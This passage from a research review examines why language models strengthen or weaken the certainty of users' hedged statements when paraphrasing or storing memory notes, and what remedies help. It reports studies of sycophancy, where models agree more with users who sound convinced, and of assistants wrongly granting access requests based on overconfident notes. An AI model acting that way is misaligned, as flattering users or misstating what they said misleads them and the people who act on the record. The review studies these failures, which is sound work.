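This is still only indirect evidence about how models restate what users said. In an answer, a hedge expresses the assistant's doubt, and a reader is usually better off with a plain correct answer. In a paraphrase of the headache message, the hedge belongs to the user, so a reward model that also sees the original might penalize a paraphrase that drops it. Fein and colleagues did not test this. An easy test would be to give a reward model the user's message and two paraphrases that differ only in whether they keep "might".

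*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and LLM judges favoured vague answers more than people did. A vague sentence can still sound certain, as in "Medication affects people in different ways." A preference for vagueness could also encourage overgeneralization, because dropping numbers and conditions makes a claim both vaguer and broader.

### Does post-training make word choice more predictable?

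Post-training may also affect restatements by concentrating a model's probability on fewer words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many highly confident wrong answers, meaning those whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95 percent.

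Post-trained models gave more highly confident wrong answers than their base versions, but not mainly because they made more mistakes. Mistral-7B's highly confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366 after post-training, while its total errors rose by only about a fifth. The chat format explains part of the increase, but three post-trained models still gave 4 to 14 times as many highly confident wrong answers as their base versions when both received the same kind of bare prompt.

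A model's next-word probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, not how certain the text sounds. A model can give "might" a probability of 99 percent. These probabilities could still affect how often a model drops a hedge. Suppose a base model is paraphrasing a hedged claim and gives "are giving" a probability of 55 percent and "might be giving" 45 percent. It will strengthen the claim in about 55 of every 100 paraphrases. If post-training raises the first probability to 95 percent, the model will strengthen the claim in about 95, although "are giving" was already the more likely wording.

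Greedy decoding has the same effect, since it would choose "are giving" every time. That could explain why it increased inflation. But if "might be giving" had been slightly more likely at the start, both changes would have helped preserve the hedge. Concentrating the probabilities can therefore amplify an existing bias towards stronger wording, but not create one.

### How do models score hedged writing?

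Developers can use language models in place of people to grade answers during post-training. If those models give hedged text lower scores, the models trained on the scores could learn to avoid hedging.

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI peer reviewers respond to hedging, using 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a less confident version of each paper, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed the papers. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the tentative one, between 1.3 and 7 times as often.

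To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers used a program to add or remove them. The table shows how often each edit lowered or raised a paper's score. The other papers received the same score both times.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 23% lower, 7% higher | 39% lower, 6% higher | 40% lower, 26% higher |
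| Remove boosters from the confident version | 15% lower, 14% higher | 23% lower, 14% higher | 31% lower, 28% higher |
| Add boosters to the tentative version | 21% lower, 7% higher | 23% lower, 12% higher | 37% lower, 22% higher |

Adding hedges lowered scores with all three reviewers, but so did adding boosters. The program inserted both by fixed rules, so some edited sentences may have read badly. Awkward wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tentative versions that Claude Opus 5 wrote also scored below the original papers with all six reviewers.

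Those tentative versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, though, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Some of the hedges also changed what the researchers appeared to have done. In a sample passage, a method that worked while "preserving" a paper's content became one that worked while "seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably give a paper a lower score if the researchers had only tried to do something.

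GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions higher than the originals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals higher. As with the early reward model, expressing doubt lowered scores more consistently than adding emphasis raised them.

Models also score hedged answers lower when they assess job candidates. Every model tested in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) did this, and the average score was 2.61 for hedged interview answers and 3.28 for confident ones.

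The scores a model gives may not predict how it writes. Of the six models acting as peer reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured confident papers over tentative ones by the largest factor. Yet when Belem and colleagues had the same model paraphrase radiology sentences, it weakened more of them than it strengthened.

### Do models overrate general statements?

Models might use generics so often because they rate them too highly. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did. On the five-point scale, the credibility gap was about 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.7 for DeepSeek.

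The models also distinguished less than laypeople did between general and restricted claims. Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered the models' ratings of its breadth less than it lowered laypeople's, if at all. A model that rates "did not increase" and "does not increase" as almost equally broad might use them interchangeably. Peters and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources in order to reduce misinformation, and so made them too accepting of scientific claims.

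The two models' ratings don't fully match their choice of wording. DeepSeek rated generics as even broader than ChatGPT-5 did. But when asked how to report a result, DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56 percent of the time, as most people did, while ChatGPT-5 preferred the generic. Even a model's stated preference may not predict what it writes, since an earlier DeepSeek model produced far more general conclusions than expert summarizers did.

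This explanation also covers only claims about whole categories. It could help explain why a model turns "the pills might give my dad headaches" into a claim about patients in general, but not why a model drops the "might" when the claim is still only about the dad.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Several of these causes could work together. A model might learn firm phrasing from news and textbooks during pretraining, use it more consistently after post-training, and drop the remaining hedges when it has to be brief. The evidence counts most strongly against belief as the main cause. The evidence on post-training comes from studies of answering and grading, and no experiment has shown that post-training inflates certainty in restatements.

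A direct test would be to give the same rewriting task to a base model and its post-trained versions. Huang and colleagues followed one LLaMA-3.1 model through successive stages of post-training using factual questions. Their design could be adapted by having each version paraphrase the same scientific findings, radiology sentences and user messages, then using the pairwise judge to compare the results with the sources. If the base model already strengthened claims as often as the others, post-training would not be the origin of the problem. If strengthening appeared only after training on people's preferences, that would be the first direct support for the RLHF explanation.

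Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompt would need a few sample paraphrases that preserve certainty, and every version should receive the same ones. A base model might also preserve certainty just by copying sentences word for word, so the researchers would need to compare outputs that reword the source to a similar degree. They could also supply the start of a paraphrase, "You think the new pills", and measure the probability each version assigns to "might be giving" and "are giving".

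Changing the task as well as the training stage would test the other explanations:

| Proposed cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How plausible the claim is, with the same hedge | Models strengthen plausible claims more often |
| Genre | The style requested, such as news or a research article | Strengthening depends on the style, even in the base model |
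| Brevity | The required length | Strengthening mostly disappears when the length stays the same |
| Post-training | The training stage | Strengthening increases after a particular stage |
| Overrated generics | Whether the model rates the general and restricted versions of a claim alike | Models broaden those claims most often |

Even if a model clearly dropped users' hedges more often after preference training, that would not prove that a penalty for hedging was the cause, because preferred answers differ from rejected ones in many other ways. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers, keeping the original preferences for one copy and adjusting them for the other so that hedged answers were preferred as often as equally good unhedged ones. If only the first copy then dropped hedges more often than before, the penalty would be the likely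 cause.

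## When does a stronger restatement do harm?

A stronger restatement does harm when it changes what someone does and they cannot check it against the original. A user who reads "So the new pills are causing the headaches" can correct it at once, but a doctor who finds the same sentence in a file cannot. Experiments show that readers and assistants respond to how certain a claim sounds. Most of these experiments used models' own answers or invented prompts, so applying the results to restatements takes some inference.

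### How readers respond to confident wording

Readers judge a text's certainty by its wording because they have little other evidence of it. Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed people about models' explanations and found that ratings of how assertive a text sounded were only weakly related to the model's internal confidence. Someone who reads a restatement similarly relies on its wording, because they cannot see how sure the original speaker was.

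*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether people act on this wording. Bilingual speakers saw geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The questions were hard so that people would depend on the reply rather than their own knowledge.

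People relied less on replies that contained a hedge. They relied more on plain replies, which had neither a hedge nor a booster, than on replies with a booster. If readers treat restatements the same way, changing "might be giving" to "are giving" could mislead them more than changing it to "are clearly giving".

Relying on a confident reply does harm only if the reply is wrong. Rathi and colleagues therefore had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and indicate how certain each answer was. GPT-4o's strongly certain answers were wrong 15 percent of the time, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. For the two Llama models, the figures were 39 and 49 percent. The equivalent figure for restatements would be the share of strengthened claims that are false. For users' guesses about symptoms, that share could be higher than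 GPT-4o's 15 percent.

The geography experiment probably overstates how much wording alone affects a reader. Participants saw only the first few words of a reply, whereas a doctor reading about the father's headaches would also have his medical record and some knowledge of the drug. The doctor may also discount "his daughter is sure it's the pills" because of who said it, but can't do so if the restatement drops the attribution as well as the hedge.

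Readers also interpret hedges differently in different languages. The same bilingual speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge more often, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that people may take each hedge less seriously as a result. A word-for-word translation from Japanese could therefore keep every hedge and still make the speaker sound less sure to an English reader.

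### When does the wording change a decision?

Whether a stronger claim changes a decision depends on how much evidence the reader needs before acting. Suppose that a doctor is deciding whether to switch the father to a different drug. Let *p* be the probability, in the doctor's view, that the pills cause the headaches. Let *B* be the benefit of switching if they do, and *C* the cost of switching if they don't. Switching is worthwhile on average when

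*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Now suppose that a note saying "might be giving him headaches" would leave the doctor 30 percent sure, and a note saying "are giving him headaches" would leave the doctor 60 percent sure. These invented numbers lead to different results for different drugs:

| Situation | Probability needed to switch | After the hedged note (30%) | After the unhedged note (60%) |
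|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good drug is available, so *C* is a quarter of *B* | 20% | Switch | Switch |
| The cost and benefit are equal | 50% | Keep the pills | Switch |
| The pills prevent strokes, so *C* is four times *B* | 80% | Keep the pills | Keep the pills |

Dropping the hedge changes the decision only in the middle row. Which row applies depends on the father's other illnesses and the alternatives, and a model writing the note usually lacks that information. It therefore can't safely treat a particular "might" as unimportant.

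Weakening a claim can do harm in the same way. Suppose the user had written, "Dad's headaches stopped when he came off the pills and came back when he restarted them." This is much better evidence than two headaches in a week, and it might make the doctor 90 percent sure that the pills were causing them. If the model wrote only that the headaches "may be related to the pills", the doctor might be 60 percent sure and, in the case in the third row, keep the father on the pills when the full report would have justified switching.

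Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people may doubt accurate information if a model hedges it unnecessarily, though they did not measure this effect. In the geography experiment, a needless hedge would have led some people to look up an answer the AI had got right. Looking it up takes a few seconds in a trivia game, but the delay could matter more in an emergency.

Adding hedges everywhere could also make them less useful. If people discount hedges in Japanese because hedging is common, readers might learn to ignore the hedges of an assistant that attaches "may" to every sentence. They would then miss the doubt in "the pills might be giving him headaches" even though the restatement preserved it.

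### How an assistant responds to a user's certainty

An assistant's paraphrase can also affect its later answers, because the paraphrase becomes part of the conversation the assistant works from. If the paraphrase makes the user sound more committed to a belief than they are, the assistant might become more likely to agree with them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* started with yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. The researchers then rewrote each question in ten ways that expressed a view without asking anything. They varied how firmly the user held the view, whether the sentence said "I" or "the user", and whether it affirmed or denied the claim. A question about the father's headaches could produce versions like these:

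- **Question:** "Are the new pills giving my dad headaches?"
- **Plain statement:** "The new pills are giving my dad headaches."
- **Belief:** "I believe the new pills are giving my dad headaches."
- **Conviction:** "I am convinced the new pills are giving my dad headaches."

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the prompts, and two other language models scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements, beliefs and convictions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among these three, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements and highest for convictions. It was also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Sycophancy was lower on medical topics than on hobbies, but phrasing still affected it.

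These results suggest that restating "I think it might be the pills" as "You're convinced it's the pills" could make an assistant more agreeable. This is an inference. AISI wrote the prompts itself and tested single replies, so no assistant was responding to its own paraphrase of a user. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since scores depended heavily on which model graded the replies.

Plain statements produced less sycophancy than stated beliefs, even though "The new pills are giving my dad headaches" sounds more certain than "I believe the new pills are giving my dad headaches". AISI concludes that models respond to how committed the user seems. Dropping "I think" could therefore make an assistant slightly less likely to flatter the user. The danger is that the assistant would treat the claim as established, as models did when they acted on unhedged memory notes.

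Turning a question into a belief may do more harm than dropping a hedge. Suppose a user asks, "Could it be the pills?" and a summary records that "the user believes the pills are causing the headaches". The largest gap AISI found was between questions and statements like these. Ramnath and colleagues found questions turned into statements among the errors in conversation summaries.

AISI also tested the opposite kind of restatement, in which a model rephrased the user's statement as a question. In one version, a second model then answered the question. In another, a single model did both. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and using two models worked best.

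This is direct evidence that restating a user's view can change the answer, although here the restatement lowered certainty instead of raising it. The rephrased question would be a poor record of what the user said, because it no longer shows that they held a view. If the software uses the question only to prepare an answer and then discards it, that loss does little harm.

### Why might commitment matter?

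A hedge may show an assistant that the user is open to correction. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models describe what they assumed about a user and score each assumption from 0 to 1. One user asked which US First Lady had a spaniel called Millie and added, "I think the answer is Laura Bush but I'm really not sure." A Llama model scored "seeking information" at 1.0 and "seeking validation" at 0.2, and its explanations mentioned the user's uncertainty.

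Shortening this to "The user thinks it was Laura Bush" would remove that evidence, and a model might then be more likely to assume that the user wanted agreement. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two versions, so this one example shows only that a model can use a hedge in this way.

They did find evidence that such assumptions affect behaviour. They changed how sycophantic the models' replies were by strengthening or weakening patterns of internal activity that corresponded to the assumptions. Most assumptions had the expected effect, but "seeking objectivity" had the opposite one. So a model may not become less sycophantic even when it correctly recognizes that a user wants an objective answer.

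*Navigating the Grey Area*, by Zhou and colleagues, found that expressions of certainty in prompts made models answer questions less accurately. The study dates from 2023, so current models may respond differently.

*Not One Belief* (2026) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect on factual questions. Its experiments separated the answer a user proposed from the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong". For short factual answers, the proposed answer had almost all the influence. If the same were true of health questions, mentioning the pills would influence the assistant whether or not the user hedged.

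The two studies don't necessarily conflict. "I think you are wrong" expresses disagreement with the model, which is different from how sure the user is of their own view. AISI also chose questions without a clear correct answer, where a model may rely more on cues from the user. The cause of two headaches in one week has a correct answer, but an assistant could not work it out from the message, so the headache case falls between the two studies' questions.

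### Can strengthening be justified?

A stronger restatement could be better than a faithful one in at least three situations. The speaker may have hedged only to be polite, may want firmer wording, or may have underestimated the evidence for their claim.

Boosters such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" can be as hard to interpret as polite hedges. Zhou and colleagues searched The Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, and found such phrases 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. People who ask questions usually lack some information, so many of these phrases probably don't express certainty. Zhou and colleagues note that people also use them to rule out options or show that they belong to a group.

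Removing a polite "I think" can give a more accurate impression of what someone meant, but it is hard to know which hedges are only polite. An editor can make the change and tell the user, for example, "I removed 'I think' from the sentence about the start time. You may want to put it back if you aren't sure." The user can then correct a wrong guess in a few seconds.

When a user asks for a firmer draft, strengthening the wording is part of the task, but an assistant can often make the request firmer without making the claim behind it more certain. For example, an email asking a doctor to act quickly could say, "Dad had two headaches last week, and I think his new pills might be the cause. Please review his prescription this week." The request and the observation are firm, while the cause is still tentative.

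A stronger restatement can do harm even when the claim is better supported than the speaker knows. Suppose the leaflet for the father's pills lists headaches as a common side effect, and an assistant relies on this to turn the family's suspicion into "the new pills are giving him headaches". The doctor probably knows what the leaflet says too, and may count the same evidence twice, once from their own knowledge and once from what looks like the family's independent observation. The assistant can avoid this by keeping the user's suspicion separate from the information in the leaflet.

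Records need stricter treatment than drafts because clinicians often add hedges to AI-drafted notes before filing them, but users may never look at a memory note. Keeping an "I think" that was only polite may make the speaker sound slightly less sure than they were, but dropping a real doubt is usually worse, because nobody can restore it later. A record also shouldn't add hedges to something the speaker reported plainly.

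### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That concerns the model's uncertainty, not the user's.

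KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, reports on a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec about using context. Under that section, a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

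The first rule clearly covers invented facts, such as a note that the user is the father's main carer. It applies less clearly to "the new pills are giving him headaches", because the user did mention the pills and the headaches. On a stricter reading, the added certainty is an inference that the model should label as its own.

The Spec also supports proposing changes openly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made. The same reasoning applies to edits, because a user who would probably accept a firmer sentence has not accepted it before seeing it.

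According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance could also apply after an assistant restates a user's guess as a fact, because the restatement creates an unsupported premise. The assistant may later have to notice that the premise came from its own paraphrase and not from the user.

Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, which makes them less useful in difficult cases. One such case is deciding whether "I think" expresses doubt or politeness. Clearer examples would help only if models followed them, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

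## Can instructions, settings or storage formats prevent it?

Several remedies reduce certainty inflation without retraining the model, but none has eliminated it in tests. It is unclear how well any of them would work on ordinary messages to an assistant, because instructions and settings have been tested mostly on scientific text, and storage formats and checks mostly on invented notes and simulated tasks.

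### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three, the five models' average CD fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites. The models still changed the certainty of about two findings in five, well above the judge's rate of false differences.

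The general instructions produced most of the improvement, lowering CD to 42.8 percent for paraphrases and 47.3 percent for news before the certainty instruction was added. The certainty instruction mainly changed the direction of the errors, as the figures for paraphrases show. The decreases are CD minus the reported increases.

| Prompt | Stronger | Weaker | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7% | 23.9% | 50.6% |
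| With the general instructions | 24.6% | 18.2% | 42.8% |
| With the certainty instruction as well | 19.4% | 20.7% | 40.1% |

For every hundred paraphrases, the certainty instruction prevented about five increases in certainty and added two or three decreases. The inflation-to-deflation ratio ended near 1, but CD fell by less than three points. Because the researchers always added the instructions in the same order, the results don't show what the certainty instruction would do alone.

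The paraphrasing prompt's rule against copying phrases may have made the task harder. Someone who wants a tidier email could instead ask the assistant to leave words such as "might" and "I think" unchanged, an instruction that should be easier to follow. Belem and colleagues suggest two other improvements, which they did not test: showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, and having it write several versions so that a checker can reject those that change the certainty.

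An instruction had a larger effect on memory notes. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon instructed the note-taking model to keep the user's hedges, attributions and references to time. With notes based on hearsay, the assistant that controlled access to a computer system then wrongly granted 10 percent of requests, down from 45 percent, and referred 70 percent to someone else, up from 35 percent. Notes based on confident statements from an authoritative source stayed confident, and the assistant acted on them correctly.

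The original extraction prompt specified short standalone facts, so the new instruction may have worked partly by overriding that requirement. The test was small, and the model still dropped the doubt from some remarks. Preserving the wording also doesn't protect against a confident lie. When Kwon attributed the false claim to sources such as "HR" or a security audit, all five models wrongly granted 83 percent of requests.

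### Asking for accuracy

A general request for accuracy can make a summary worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with two longer prompts, one telling the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, the other telling it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 80 restricted conclusions in medical abstracts each model turned into general ones.

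| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Across all the summaries of abstracts, the odds of a general conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. The accuracy prompt's effect varied widely between models. It more than doubled the number of general conclusions from DeepSeek, barely changed the number from LLaMA and reduced the number from Claude.

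Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to "ironic rebound" in people, who may think of a pink elephant more often when told not to. They did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the models did not treat generic statements as inaccurate. That would explain why the prompt did not help, but not why DeepSeek became so much worse.

The wording of the instructions does not fully explain why they helped in one study and backfired in the other. Belem and colleagues named the property they wanted to preserve, but CD also fell with their general instructions, and one of these, "Do not hallucinate," is about as vague as a request to avoid inaccuracies.

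The two teams also measured different properties of claims, one their scope and the other their certainty. Neither team measured both in the same texts, although an accuracy prompt could broaden a claim while preserving its hedge. The teams also used different models and tasks. One had models summarize whole abstracts, and the other had them rewrite single sentences.

Until someone tests both on the same texts, naming each property separately seems safer. A user could write, "Keep my hedges, and don't extend what I said beyond my dad or last week." Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report study results in the past tense. The same rule might stop "he had two last week" from becoming "he gets two a week", but they did not test it.

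### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) removes the randomness. The two studies reached opposite results on temperature.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing abstracts | Paraphrasing single findings or rewriting them as news |
| Models | Released by early 2025 | Five models tested in 2026 |
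| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Measure | Whether the conclusion is general | Whether certainty differs from the source |
| Result at zero | 76% lower odds of a general conclusion | 9–20% more distortion, mostly increases |

A 76 percent reduction in odds means that if 60 percent of summaries had a general conclusion at a temperature of 0.7, about 26 percent would have one at zero. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a temperature of zero for important summaries. But they produced only 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries at that setting, so their estimate is based on less than a tenth of the data.

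Belem and colleagues ran all five models at both temperature settings on the same findings, and distortion rose in every model. Their result is the better evidence on how temperature affects certainty, although they don't make clear whether the 9 to 20 percent increase is relative or in percentage points. They also note that earlier studies found less distortion of other kinds at lower temperatures.

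Both results could be right, because a model's most probable wording might keep the past tense of an abstract but still drop a "might". So lowering the temperature is not a general remedy. Developers would have to test it on their own task, and many chat products don't let users change the setting.

### Storing certainty in its own field

A memory system can store certainty separately from the claim. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon proposes a record with four labelled fields. If the user sent the headache message on November 3, 2026, the system could store two records:

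| Field | Suspicion | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | The new pills are giving the user's dad headaches | The user's dad had two headaches in one week |
| SOURCE | The user | The user |
| CERTAINTY | Hedged | Asserted |
| AS_OF | November 3, 2026 | Week of October 26, 2026 |

Using two records keeps the doubt about the cause from spreading to the headaches themselves.

Kwon tested whether labels help a model preserve the stated certainty of claims when it compresses its notes. Each of 60 invented claims, on subjects such as medicine, news and office projects, was written once with its source and certainty in labelled fields and once with the same words in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed each note, along with seven unrelated ones, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether that text presented the claim as fact, presented it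 as uncertain or left it out.

| Test | Kept with labelled fields | Kept in brackets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 15.6 |

Kwon calculated the differences before rounding. The test on new claims is especially useful because Kwon published the claims and a prediction before running it. The labelled form did better on 38 of those claims and worse on one.

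Even with labels, Haiku failed to preserve how certain a claim was about 70 percent of the time, often because it left out the whole claim. Leaving out a doubtful claim is usually less misleading than storing it as fact. With a limit of 25 words, Haiku stored 11 percent of the labelled claims as plain facts, compared with 28 percent of the bracketed ones.

Kwon then varied the format to find out what affected retention. Adding labels raised it by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Lengthening the bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence helped neither model. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences instead of a short phrase raised retention by 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet. Overall, Kwon could not detect a difference between full sentences and labelled fields, so developers may not need labels to preserve certainty.

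The benefit depends on how tightly the system compresses its notes, and it was small when the notes could be longer. It also nearly disappeared on Sonnet when sources disagreed, because the record has only one SOURCE field. If the user blames the pills and a pharmacist blames poor sleep, that field has to hold both views. Kwon suggests allowing several sources but has not tested that. Both models in the experiment are Claude models, and Kwon wrote all the claims.

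An assistant may also ignore a label that is kept. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon added an "unverified" tag to confident notes from mem0. The rate of wrongly granted requests fell from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. In a similar test, a direct instruction to distrust the memory stopped almost all wrong grants, but it also made the assistant refer every request to someone else when the memory was correct.

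Kwon concludes from those tests that the claim itself should sound tentative. In the sample record, the CLAIM field sounds certain on its own, so a program that displayed only that field would present the suspicion as fact. A safer record might read "The new pills might be giving the user's dad headaches" and also mark the claim as hedged. Kwon did not test that combination.

### Checking a note before storing it

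Kwon designed FACTWASH as a write-time gate that checks each note before the system stores it. For the note "Father gets headaches from new medication", it would flag the missing hedges and return the verdict "rewrite". The system could then store a corrected note or hold the original for review. FACTWASH can also return verdicts to accept a note, reject it or mark it as uncheckable.

The note "Father's medication causes migraines" would be uncheckable, because it shares none of the message's main words.

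On notes from conversations containing hearsay, about one flag in four was a false alarm. On business email, where lost hedges were rare, about two in three were false. Kwon therefore recommends reviewing flagged notes instead of blocking them automatically. The gate also can't detect when a claim has become broader. When Kwon tried a simple rule for this, it flagged 86 of 89 acceptable notes, because ordinary summaries often drop descriptive words.

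A corrected note may lose its corrections when a model rewrites it. In a ten-note pilot test described in *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon had a model restore the missing wording in eight notes. When a model later compressed the notes, it removed the restored wording, and the repairs changed none of the final results. A gate may therefore need to check each new version against the original message.

Labelled records are easier to check. Kwon's program applies three rules:

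- If the source hedges, CERTAINTY cannot be "asserted".
- If the source names a speaker, SOURCE cannot be empty.
- If the source gives a date, AS_OF cannot be empty.

The program still needs word lists to recognize hedges in the source, so it will miss unusual ones. It also can't check whether SOURCE names the right person.

### Removing unsupported entries

Min and Chen check the summaries that agents use when a conversation grows too long. Their method splits a summary into entries and retrieves relevant results from the agent's earlier actions. A separate model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. The method deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

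In one task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out the line about meditation, and the agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. The checker scored that summary entry 0.15 and removed it. The agent then followed the original instruction, changed the answer for meditation to "no", and succeeded in all three runs.

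Min and Chen tested the method on two sets of tasks with two models. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average success rose in three of the four combinations and fell by one point in the other. The separate checker mattered, because when the same model wrote and checked the summary, reliability was lower than with no checking in three of the four combinations.

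The method checks where information came from, but not how certain it was. If it counted user messages as sources, it could keep "The new pills are giving the user's dad headaches", because the user's message mentions both the pills and the headaches. The current version doesn't count them, on the assumption that the agent can still see the original instruction. But the agent may no longer see a remark made early in a long chat, so the method could delete both the suspicion and the report of two headaches. Min and Chen say that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in such conversations, but they have not tested this.

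### Quoting the user and asking for confirmation

Storing the user's exact words preserves every hedge but takes more space. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also tested how models acted on messages stored word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests, but the other four models wrongly granted 72 percent, the same share as with mem0's confident notes.

The stored remark had an attribution but no "might", so this result does not show that most models ignore quoted hedges. A quotation of the headache message would keep both "I think" and "might", which could have more effect. An assistant could also store a short note for searching and a quotation for checking what the user said, but Kwon did not test that design.

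The assistant could also ask the user to confirm a note before storing it, but none of the experiments in this section tested this. The closest evidence is a test in which Kwon gave three models a directory that was always correct to compare with a false memory. The models wrongly granted no requests and did not have to refer any to someone else. Users are a similar second source for what they meant, but a less reliable one, because they can click "yes" without reading.

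The wording of the question would matter. "Shall I remember that the new pills are giving your dad headaches?" invites the user to approve the inflated version. "You said the pills might be causing the headaches. Is that still only a suspicion?" keeps the doubt and lets the user report anything they have learned since. Asking about every note would soon annoy users, so an assistant could ask only when a gate flags a note or when someone else is likely to act on it.

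## How could a model be trained to preserve certainty?

No published study appears to have trained a model to keep a speaker's expressed certainty when it paraphrases, summarizes or simplifies. Belem and colleagues suggest such training only as future work. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), which tested three models on hospital and pathology notes, does the same.

Results from Du and colleagues suggest that models recognize uncertainty better than they preserve it. Given short extracts and definitions of five levels of certainty, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 78 percent of the time. When it summarized or simplified whole documents, it kept the right level for only 39 to 46 percent of the medical conditions it mentioned. The comparison is rough because choosing a level for an extract is an easier task, but a model that can already recognize uncertainty may mainly need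 to be told or trained to preserve it. An instruction to preserve it raised the best model's result to 62.5 percent, and training would have to beat that figure on this kind of text.

Researchers have tested the main training methods on related problems. A developer could use supervised examples, preference pairs or a reward, or apply all three in turn.

### Examples of faithful restatements

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce good examples. A developer could build a set of them like this:

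1. Collect messages at every level of certainty, from "it might be the pills" to "he had two headaches last week".
2. Have people or a strong model write several restatements of each message.
3. Have the pairwise judge compare each restatement with its source in both orders, and keep those it calls equally certain both times.
4. Have people check a sample for lost attributions and broadened claims, which the judge doesn't measure.
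5. Train the model to predict the remaining restatements token by token.

The third step discards many good examples but lets few bad ones through. Suppose that of 100 restatements, 60 are faithful, 27 are too strong and 13 are too weak. If the judge made errors at the same rates as in its controlled test, it would keep about 37 of the faithful restatements and one of the other 40. In practice, more bad examples would probably get through, because the changes in that test were deliberate and easier to notice.

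The closest tested method teaches models to express their own uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues had each model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. They added "possible" to an answer if about half of the model's answers to that question agreed with it, and "likely" if about two-thirds did. They then trained each model on its own hedged answers.

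They scored the results with a formula that could also work for restatements:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |D − C|

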